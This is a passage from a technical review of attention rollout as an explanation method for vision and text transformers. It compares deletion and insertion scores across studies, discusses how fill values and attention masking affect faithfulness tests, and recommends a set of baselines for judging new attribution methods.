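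Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and gradient rollout are the strongest class-specific methods, and they describe this as consistent with Barekatain and Glocker's study. The agreement is limited because Barekatain and Glocker tested no other class-specific methods. In both studies, the order of the two methods can change, depending on the model in one and on how patches are removed in the other. On blood cells, Grad-CAM's insertion score is 0.30 higher than gradient rollout's with DINO and 0.04 lower with Swin, although both methods have access to the class on both models.

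## When does rollout score well, and how far can the tests be trusted?

The strongest evidence for rollout comes from a test on maps of silicon wafers in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, May 2026). Each map is 64 by 64 pixels, and each pixel marks a working chip, a faulty chip or the background around the wafer. The classifier has to assign each map to one of eight patterns of faulty chips, such as a ring or a scratch, or to "no pattern".

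Their transformer, ViT-Tiny, has 12 layers and divides the map into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, the value of the background. These are the scores for one trained copy of the model on 198 test maps:

| Ranking of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Random | 0.480 | 0.480 |
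| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |

Rollout is far better than random here. Removing the 5% of pixels it scores highest lowers the model's confidence by an average of 36 percentage points. Two further training runs gave deletion scores of 0.223 and 0.188, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

Rollout did best on patterns with a clear shape and location. Its average deletion score was 0.07 for a cluster in the center and 0.09 for a ring at the edge, but 0.35 for scratches. It was 0.59 for wafers with no pattern, which isn't surprising, since no group of pixels accounts for the answer "none".

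### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues explain the result with what they call the native-readout hypothesis, that a method's faithfulness is limited by how far its calculation is from the operations the model uses to reach its decision. Rollout is calculated directly from the attention matrices, which carry information from the patches to CLS, while Grad-CAM has to reconstruct importance from gradients. The hypothesis requires only that rollout start from operations on the path to the output, so the model doesn't have to compute rollout's matrix product.

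They also ran Grad-CAM on three other models, two convolutional and one Swin transformer, and got average deletion scores between 0.43 and 0.53. These scores only weakly support the hypothesis because different models may lose confidence at different speeds, regardless of which parts of the image are removed. Grad-CAM was also at a disadvantage on such small images. The last stage of the Swin model has only 2 by 2 positions, so Grad-CAM can do little more than rank the four quarters of the wafer.

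Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny itself should be a fairer comparison, but its score of 0.492 may come from a faulty setup. The study takes Grad-CAM's features from the last encoder layer. If it uses that layer's output, the gradients for the patches are zero, because the classifier uses only the CLS vector at that point. Nishankar and colleagues take the features from the start of the last layer for this reason. The only Grad-CAM map of ViT-Tiny in the wafer study is blank, so it ranks the pixels arbitrarily, which would explain a score so close to random.

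The comparison with last-layer attention is more reliable. Like rollout, this method uses attention directly, but from only one layer. Over three training runs, last-layer attention averaged 0.367 and rollout averaged 0.211 (lower is better), and rollout's worst run beat last-layer attention's best. So combining layers helped a lot on this task, unlike in the breast MRI study, where last-layer attention did as well as rollout.

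Jia and colleagues attribute about 42% of rollout's lead over Grad-CAM to reading attention directly and 52% to combining layers. The remaining 6% appears because they measure the total lead against Grad-CAM on the convolutional models. They explain it as the two effects not adding up exactly, but the effects do add up exactly to rollout's lead over Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny. The 42% also depends on the doubtful Grad-CAM score, so it is poor evidence for the hypothesis.

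It would have been useful to test first-layer attention too, because it did almost as well as rollout in the 2020 sentence model. If the same were true on wafers, much of rollout's gain over last-layer attention would come from using early layers rather than from multiplying attention matrices across layers.

### RISE and the limits of the hypothesis

RISE does not use the model's internals, yet its deletion score on ViT-Tiny, where lower is better, is less than half of rollout's. On the other three models, RISE scores between 0.09 and 0.13. Jia and colleagues conclude that the large differences between models explained with their usual methods come from the methods, and that native readout does not guarantee the best explanation.

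RISE has an advantage in this test because it covers random parts of the map with zeros and records the model's confidence, which is close to what the deletion test measures. It also needed 4,000 forward passes per map, while rollout needs one. Rollout improves on the random score by two-thirds as much as RISE does, which is a good result for a single forward pass.

### Replacing zero with blur

Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test with a blurred copy of the wafer map as the fill value.

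| Model and method | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The study calls this a reversal of the order. More exactly, the two transformers swap places with the two convolutional models, while the order within each pair stays the same. Rollout drops from a clear lead to third place.

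Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring doesn't fully remove a compact defect. A blurred cluster of faulty chips still leaves a darker or lighter patch in the right place, which the classifier may recognize. For wafers, they prefer setting chips to zero because zero is the background value, so a zeroed chip looks like an empty spot.

That is a reasonable defense of the zero test, but the blur test lacks a random ranking as a baseline. If ViT-Tiny stays confident whichever pixels we blur, every ranking would score badly on it, and 0.693 could still be better than chance. The blur results therefore undermine the comparison between models, but we can't tell from them whether rollout's ranking on ViT-Tiny is wrong.

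### Photographs of damaged products

The study's second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of products and materials such as leather, carpet and metal nuts. The task is to tell defective items from good ones. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet, and each was trained only once for this task.

Here rollout's deletion score was 0.770 (lower is better), the worst of the four pairings of model and method. Grad-CAM scored between 0.413 and 0.671 on the other models. On the transformer, rollout again beat last-layer attention (0.857) but lost to RISE (0.656). Rollout beat RISE on the insertion test, where higher is better, by 0.855 to 0.792.

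Rollout still located the defects best. The overlap between its maps and the outlined defects averaged 0.244, compared with 0.116 for RISE on the same model and at most 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the others. Jia and colleagues take this as a case where a map locates the defect without ranking the pixels by how much the model relies on them.

The deletion test may be partly to blame. All 200 test photographs show defective items, and a block of missing pixels may look like damage. Insertion starts from an empty image, yet the insertion scores on this dataset run from 0.79 to 0.94. A score of 0.94 means that the model's confidence averaged 94% across all steps, including those where almost none of the photograph was visible. If the model already classifies a nearly empty image as defective, removing the real defect can't lower its confidence much, and the scores depend heavily on how each model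 responds to missing pixels.

### Recommender systems

A second favorable result comes from models that predict which film, game or product a person will choose next. Baumhauer (2021) tested two such transformers on four datasets in *Is attention explanation?*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh. The tokens are the items the person chose before. In SASRec, each item can attend only to earlier ones, as in a decoder, while in BERT4Rec attention runs in both directions.

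Rollout's ranking of the items correlated very strongly with a gradient-based ranking in almost all cases, and at least moderately in the rest. Baumhauer argues that this contradicts Jain and Wallace's case against attention as an explanation, at least for recommender systems. He thinks the correlations they found were low partly because the vectors already mixed several inputs.

The thesis also deleted the top-ranked items step by step and measured how the predictions changed. Rollout did about as well as the gradient ranking. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the correlation because it involves the model's response, but it only shows that rollout matches one simple method. The thesis left out gradient-weighted rollout, which usually beats plain rollout on images, after unpromising early trials.

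It is unclear why rollout agrees so well with gradients here and so poorly on DistilBERT. Depth may be one reason, since the experiments include models with a single attention block, where there is little mixing for rollout to misestimate.

### A test that can't tell the methods apart

Results for or against rollout are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. The faithfulness correlation in the August 2026 benchmark, for example, shows almost nothing, because every method scored close to zero on ViT-B/16. Rollout scored −0.023, and the other methods ranged from −0.027 to 0.023.

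For each photograph, Nishankar and colleagues changed 20 random sets of 224 features and correlated the change in the output with the sum of each set's attributions. As in the faithfulness estimate, each set is too small a part of the image to change the output much. Because the features in each set are also scattered across the picture, the sums are similar and no set covers a whole object.

We can check how much of the result is noise. If two lists of 20 numbers have nothing to do with each other, their correlation still varies from case to case, with a standard deviation of about

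$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20-1}}\approx0.23$$

The benchmark's scores for single images vary between photographs with a median standard deviation of 0.234, about as much as they would if the attributions were unrelated to the output.

Occlusion is an even clearer example of the problem. It scores parts of an image by covering them and measuring the drop in the output, so it should do well on any test of this kind, but its faithfulness correlation on ViT-B/16 is 0.001.

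Nishankar and colleagues also used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each model and checks whether some rank consistently higher than others. For faithfulness correlation the p-value was 0.57, so differences at least this large would be common even if all the methods were equally good. The same test on the same eight models showed clear differences between the methods on the pointing game, stability and sparseness. As with the faithfulness estimate, the test did not include rollout.

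Rollout's average of −0.023 is no evidence against it. If the errors on the 1,000 photographs were independent, each average would be uncertain by only about 0.007, and −0.023 would be significantly below zero. But by the same calculation, Grad-CAM++ would be significantly faithful on one model (0.085) and significantly unfaithful on another (−0.041), and most methods flip in a similar way. The averages evidently vary for reasons other than the choice of photographs, and the benchmark used a single random seed. The paper limits its conclusion to this setup, which used 20 sets per image instead of the software's default of 100.

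### How the fill value changes the ranking of methods

The problem seen on wafers when the fill changed from zero to blur also occurs elsewhere. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) varied the fill value (the "baseline" of the title) in deletion tests of more than 15 attribution methods. The tests used over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a convolutional network, with fills that included noise, single colors, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one fill to another, and the same instability appeared on a Vision Transformer.

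They also proved that this can happen in a model as simple as a weighted sum. Suppose the output is $2x_1+x_2$, with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=5$.

| How the test changes a feature | Change from $x_1$ | Change from $x_2$ | Feature that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 2 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| Add noise between 0 and 1 (average effect) | 1 | 0.5 | $x_1$ |

When a test replaces features with zero, a feature's effect is its weight times its value. Picard and colleagues show that input × gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE then give the best possible ranking. When the test adds noise instead, the effect depends only on the weight, and saliency and SmoothGrad perform best. Both results are valid. The first test measures the effect of removing a feature and the second measures the effect of changing it slightly, so a method can be accurate for one and not the other.

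A rollout score from a deletion test can therefore be interpreted only if the fill value is known. This matters most when the gaps between methods are small. Rollout's shortfall on ImageNet might shrink or grow with another fill value, and the published experiments don't show by how much.

### Images the model never saw

Insertion rankings were more stable in the same study, but Picard and colleagues distrust them because much of the insertion score comes from images that are highly unusual to the model. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the model's internal features for it with those for the most similar ordinary image. The images were still highly unusual when insertion reached 80% of its score, but still fairly normal when deletion reached 80% of its own.

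A classifier learns from complete photographs, so sharp edges and black squares can change its output on their own. The defective products above probably show the opposite error, where the strange input keeps the classifier's confidence high.

A better fill value can reduce the problem, but Picard and colleagues found that the common fills that removed more information also produced more unusual images. Most fills also weren't neutral, since the model often still predicted some class with confidence when the fill covered the whole image. They instead generate a fill image whose features in the model's second-to-last layer are zero, and report a better trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic. Each model needs its own fill image.

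### What attention masking changes

Transformers also allow tokens to be removed without a fill value. Attention masking sets the removed tokens' match scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their attention weights become exactly zero and the remaining weights grow proportionally to sum to 1. If CLS gives three patches weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

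A black patch is still a token with a vector, so other tokens can attend to it and its blackness can affect the model's output. A masked patch contributes nothing. Picard and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that removal is slightly better defined for Vision Transformers because they handle an image as separate patches. A convolutional network has no equivalent of masking because it needs a value at every pixel.

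Even with masking, the input is still unfamiliar to the model. A model that always had 196 patches in training may behave oddly with 20, and the remaining tokens receive larger weights than usual. Further training with patches missing, as in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, makes the test fairer, but the tested model then differs slightly from the original.

The fill value can't explain all of rollout's poor results, because the breast MRI study and the BERT test by You and colleagues both used attention masking.

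### Does disagreement with other methods count against rollout?

Many papers judge an attribution method by how well it agrees with another one. Neely and colleagues call this "agreement as evaluation" and argue that researchers should stop using it for attention-based explanations.

One study compared rollout on DistilBERT with five other methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values. DeepLIFT scores each word by how the model's activations differ from those for a neutral input. Over five text datasets, rollout's average Kendall's tau with these methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. By the usual reasoning, such low agreement would count as evidence against rollout.

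But the other methods agreed with each other no better than they did with rollout. The two approximations of Shapley values, which are supposed to estimate the same thing, had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18. The only moderate correlations were between methods that share most of their calculation. Without those pairs, the five methods have a mean correlation of 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with rollout. Low agreement can't show which of two methods is wrong, and if it counted against rollout here, it would count against the other methods too.

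Neely and colleagues give two more reasons. First, correlation over a full ranking can be low even when the heat maps look alike. In one film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but their average correlation was 0.01 because they ranked the less important words differently. Baumhauer's thesis also found evidence that unimportant items can hide agreement about the most important ones. Second, there may be no single correct ranking. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it isn't obvious which should rank higher.

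Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because most methods measure different quantities. For example, a gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a word, while leaving the word out measures the effect of a large one. If two methods claim to measure the same quantity and give different answers, at least one is wrong.

If rollout's low agreement with gradients on DistilBERT doesn't show that it is unfaithful, its high agreement on recommender models doesn't show that it is faithful either.

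They suggest trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly along with other diagnostic tests. This recommendation is less convincing than their criticism, because matching intuition shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

### Which results measure the model's response?

Neely and colleagues treat leaving words out as one more attribution method, so they count Abnar and Zuidema's blank-out comparison as agreement too. There is something to this, since blanking out one word at a time gives a ranking with its own blind spots, such as redundancy. Still, each blank-out score records what the model did when its input changed. A gradient score only predicts what it would do after a change of any size that matters to a user. It therefore makes sense to separate the evidence against rollout along this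 line:

| Evidence | Rollout's result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, deleting words or replacing them with padding | worse than raw attention in 9 of 12 comparisons | response to removal |
| VisualBERT and LXMERT, removing tokens | worse than raw attention on 4 of 5 measures | response to removal |
| BERT, blanking out words around a hidden verb | correlation of −0.10 before further training, −0.07 after | response to removal |
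| BERT, masking single words | correlations of 0.08 and 0.04 | response to removal |
| ImageNet, removing patches or pixels | above chance, below the best gradient-based methods | response to removal |
| Photographs with two kinds of object | far below methods that use the class | response to removal |
| DistilBERT, five other methods | Kendall's tau of 0.05 to 0.27 | agreement |
| DistilBERT, gradients | correlation of 0.13 | agreement |
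| BERT, gradients (the GlobEnc comparison) | correlation of −0.24 on SST2 | agreement |
| Age prediction, GradientExplainer | correlation near zero over all variables | agreement |

The results in the last four rows are weak evidence of faithfulness because they use gradients as the standard. They include the most negative correlation in the table, −0.24 on SST2, and everything known about rollout on DistilBERT. The large gains that GlobEnc reported from adding vector lengths and measured residual shares are weak evidence for the same reason.

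The removal results on text are harder to dismiss because they come from four studies that each removed words differently, by deleting them, replacing them with padding, blanking them or masking them. No single fill value can therefore account for the pattern. Only the masking study may have used a nonstandard version of rollout. Removal results on photographs are milder, except when a picture shows several kinds of object.

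## What does beating rollout show about a new method?

Beating rollout shows that a new method improves on one class-agnostic use of attention that takes little compute, but it may not improve on the best existing methods. In the BiCAM experiments, the lead over rollout is about nine times the lead over the strongest competitor.

A faithfulness score means little by itself because it depends on the model, the images and the fill value. In the breast MRI study, for example, random rankings scored 0.355 in deletion when Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black and 0.512 when they masked attention to the patches. A score becomes interpretable when it is compared with a baseline tested under the same conditions. If a paper claims that people should use its new method, the right baseline is the best method they could already run, but if it claims that one new component helps, the right baseline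 is the same method without that component.

### The margins in the BiCAM paper

Su and Luo report the faithfulness scores of BiCAM and three existing methods side by side. Subtracting them gives these margins:

| Images | BiCAM's lead over rollout | BiCAM's lead over AGCAM, the next best |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.261 | 0.027 |

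On VOC, BiCAM's score is 3.1 times rollout's but only 8% higher than AGCAM's. The paper reports the comparisons with stronger methods too, but a paper that tested only rollout could have reported just the larger margins, and its numbers would still have been correct.

The smaller margins are also more sensitive to settings. BiCAM has a temperature setting that controls how evenly it spreads the attention weights. Raising it from 1 to 3 increases the VOC score from 0.447 to 0.490, a bigger difference than BiCAM's lead over AGCAM. Using only the last layer lowers the score to 0.350, which is below AGCAM's 0.427 but still more than twice rollout's score. Beating rollout therefore doesn't show whether a version of BiCAM improves on existing methods.

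Beating rollout also can't show which part of BiCAM helps, because the two methods differ in several ways at once. Unlike rollout, BiCAM uses gradients, value vectors and negative scores, and it adds up the last eight layers instead of multiplying all 12. Su and Luo's test of the layers is more informative. Restricting BiCAM to the last eight layers raised its overlap with the target objects from 28% to 37%, but lowered its faithfulness slightly, from 0.475 to 0.463.

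### How recent papers use rollout

Rollout still has the status of a standard method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names it as one of two attribution methods that have become standard for transformers, along with relevance propagation. PyHealth's documentation calls it the "standard baseline" for gradient-based attention methods. In practice, recent papers use it in quite different ways:

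| Paper | Role of rollout | Rollout settings | Random ranking | Last-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Luo | one of three existing methods | not stated | no | no |
| Nishankar and colleagues | one of 13 methods | formula given | only for locating objects | no |
| Poolpol and colleagues | one of seven methods | no formula | yes | yes |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* | main method | formula given | yes | yes |
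| Schinagl and colleagues | not in the main comparison | – | no | no |

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) shows the risk of comparing very few methods. It proposes a model that outlines foot ulcers in photographs, and compares rollout only with Grad-CAM. Rollout's combined score, insertion minus deletion, is −0.069. The paper treats values closer to zero as more faithful, but higher values are normally better on this measure. If the insertion and deletion tests use the same fill value, a random ranking should average zero, so rollout seems to have done worse than chance. Another method could score higher than rollout in this comparison and still be no better than a random ranking.

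The wafer study has the opposite problem, because its weak comparisons favor rollout. It mainly emphasizes that rollout's deletion score is less than half of Grad-CAM's on other models, but Grad-CAM was close to chance on all three: 0.486 against 0.498 for random on ResNet18, 0.544 against 0.508 on DenseNet121, and 0.440 against 0.475 on Swin. Comparing rollout with a random ranking on its own model gives better evidence for rollout than its lead over Grad-CAM does.

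Some papers now leave out plain rollout. *DAVE* (2026) compares its method with three general gradient methods, LeGrad, AttnLRP and the LRP-based method by Chefer and colleagues. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares its method with gradient-weighted rollout, AttnLRP and SmoothGrad on one photograph of a dog and a cat. Its method directly optimizes the quantity that this test measures, and the paper concludes only that the algorithm also works on Vision Transformers.

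Weak baselines are still a problem when a comparison leaves out rollout. Schinagl and colleagues train a network, AHA, to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. On ViT-B/16, the gap between its two scores is 0.261 larger than Grad-CAM's but 0.023 smaller than that of TIS, which removes groups of tokens and records the model's response. AHA overtakes TIS, by 0.031, only after three extra optimization steps per image.

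### The same baseline can score differently

A margin also depends on who ran the baseline. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues. That study adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before explaining the classifier's output. The test measures how well each map separates an object from its background after an attacker has slightly altered the image, so it concerns localization rather than faithfulness. These are the average overlaps on the same type of Vision Transformer:

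| Method | Hu and colleagues | Kurek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Chefer and colleagues' LRP-based method | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| LRP-based method with denoising | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Rollout with denoising | – | 0.58 |

The LRP-based method led rollout by 0.06 in the original study, but this lead disappeared in the reproduction. Kurek and colleagues suspect that the original results came from newer code, which they couldn't obtain. They don't attribute the difference to rollout's settings, which couldn't fully explain it because both methods' scores changed.

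The last row matters more for judging new methods. In the reproduction, the LRP-based method with denoising beats plain rollout by 0.06, but rollout with denoising does just as well. So on this model, the whole lead came from denoising, which can be added to either method. On DeiT, denoising helped the LRP-based method but not rollout, and the lead was 0.13 with denoising applied to both. Giving the baseline the same preprocessing is the only way to tell these cases apart.

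### Why keep rollout as a baseline?

Rollout adds little computation to a forward pass. Its standard version uses no random sampling, so the same model and image give the same map, apart from tiny numerical differences. RISE and SmoothGrad use random samples, so their scores can vary between runs. But rollout's average score still depends on the images and on the trained copy of the model.

Rollout is also a good test of whether a method that needs more computation adds anything to attention alone. In the breast MRI study, for example, both versions of GMAR did worse than plain rollout in deletion, so weighting the heads by gradients brought no benefit there. Losing to rollout can be more informative than beating it, because a loss shows that a simpler calculation would have been enough.

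### Why shouldn't rollout be the standard to beat?

Beating rollout says little about how good a new method is, mainly because rollout is often weaker than methods that take as little compute. On text, raw attention weights beat rollout in most of the removal tests that included both, so a new method could beat rollout by a wide margin there and still be worse than the raw weights.

Rollout is also easy for class-specific methods to beat, because it doesn't use the class being explained. It can't serve as a common standard across models because there is no agreed way to apply it to Swin and several other transformers.

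Beating rollout can still be a real achievement, as it would be on the wafer maps, where rollout was far better than both random and last-layer attention. Researchers need the other baselines to tell whether rollout is strong on a given task.

### A fair comparison set

The evidence supports comparing a new method with six others. None of the papers in the table above includes all six. The breast MRI study includes the first four, and the wafer study includes a random ranking, last-layer attention, rollout and a perturbation method.

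**A random ranking** shows whether the test can detect a good map at all. When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black, their six class-specific maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, while random rankings scored 0.355. When they masked attention instead, all six maps beat the random rankings. Without the random ranking, a reader might mistake small differences in the black-patch test for differences in quality. For photographs, a fixed map that always highlights the center would also be a useful comparison.

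Comparing rollout with last-layer attention shows whether combining layers helps, as it did on the wafer maps but not in the breast MRI study. First-layer attention is also worth including in the comparison, because it takes no extra computation and nearly matched rollout in the 2020 sentence model.

Comparing a new method with rollout shows whether it adds anything to a simple combination of all layers. Several calculations are called rollout, so the paper should state how its version merges heads, whether it discards small weights, what share it gives the residual connection and which layers it uses. Otherwise, readers can't tell which version the new method has beaten.

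Comparing a new method with a gradient-weighted attention method shows whether it does more than add class information to attention. The BiCAM paper includes one such baseline, AGCAM, and BiCAM's lead over it is almost 90% smaller than its lead over rollout. Gradient rollout is another good baseline because its procedure is close to rollout's.

**A relevance-propagation method** covers parts of the model that attention weights leave out. The paper should say which propagation rules the method uses, because CP-LRP and AttnLRP can give quite different results.

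**A perturbation reference**, such as RISE, occlusion or Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values by testing random groups of features), measures how the model responds when parts of the input are missing. It shows how much room for improvement the faster methods leave. On the wafer maps, comparison with RISE showed that rollout's deletion score, though good, was far from the best possible.

A method can do better than this reference. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) tests a model that produces an explanation along with its prediction. The model's explanations matched or beat Kernel SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons. The paper notes that Kernel SHAP is an estimate from a limited number of samples.

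Whether a new method beats a perturbation method can also depend on the perturbation method's settings. On the photographs of damaged products, RISE with an 8 by 8 mask grid had a deletion score of 0.656 on ViT-Tiny, better than rollout's 0.770. With a 16 by 16 grid, RISE scored 0.989, although that test used 50 photographs instead of 200.

Class-agnostic and class-specific maps need separate scores. In the breast MRI study, gradient rollout's lead over rollout on the deletion test almost disappeared when it had no access to the class. If a paper reports only the class-specific lead, readers can't tell how much of it comes from a better way of combining attention.

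The class-specific comparison should use photographs that contain several kinds of object, with a separate map for each kind. The class-agnostic comparison should measure how much all the class probabilities change when patches are removed, rather than use maps averaged over the classes. Both comparisons should include the random ranking, and also the new method if it has a class-agnostic version.
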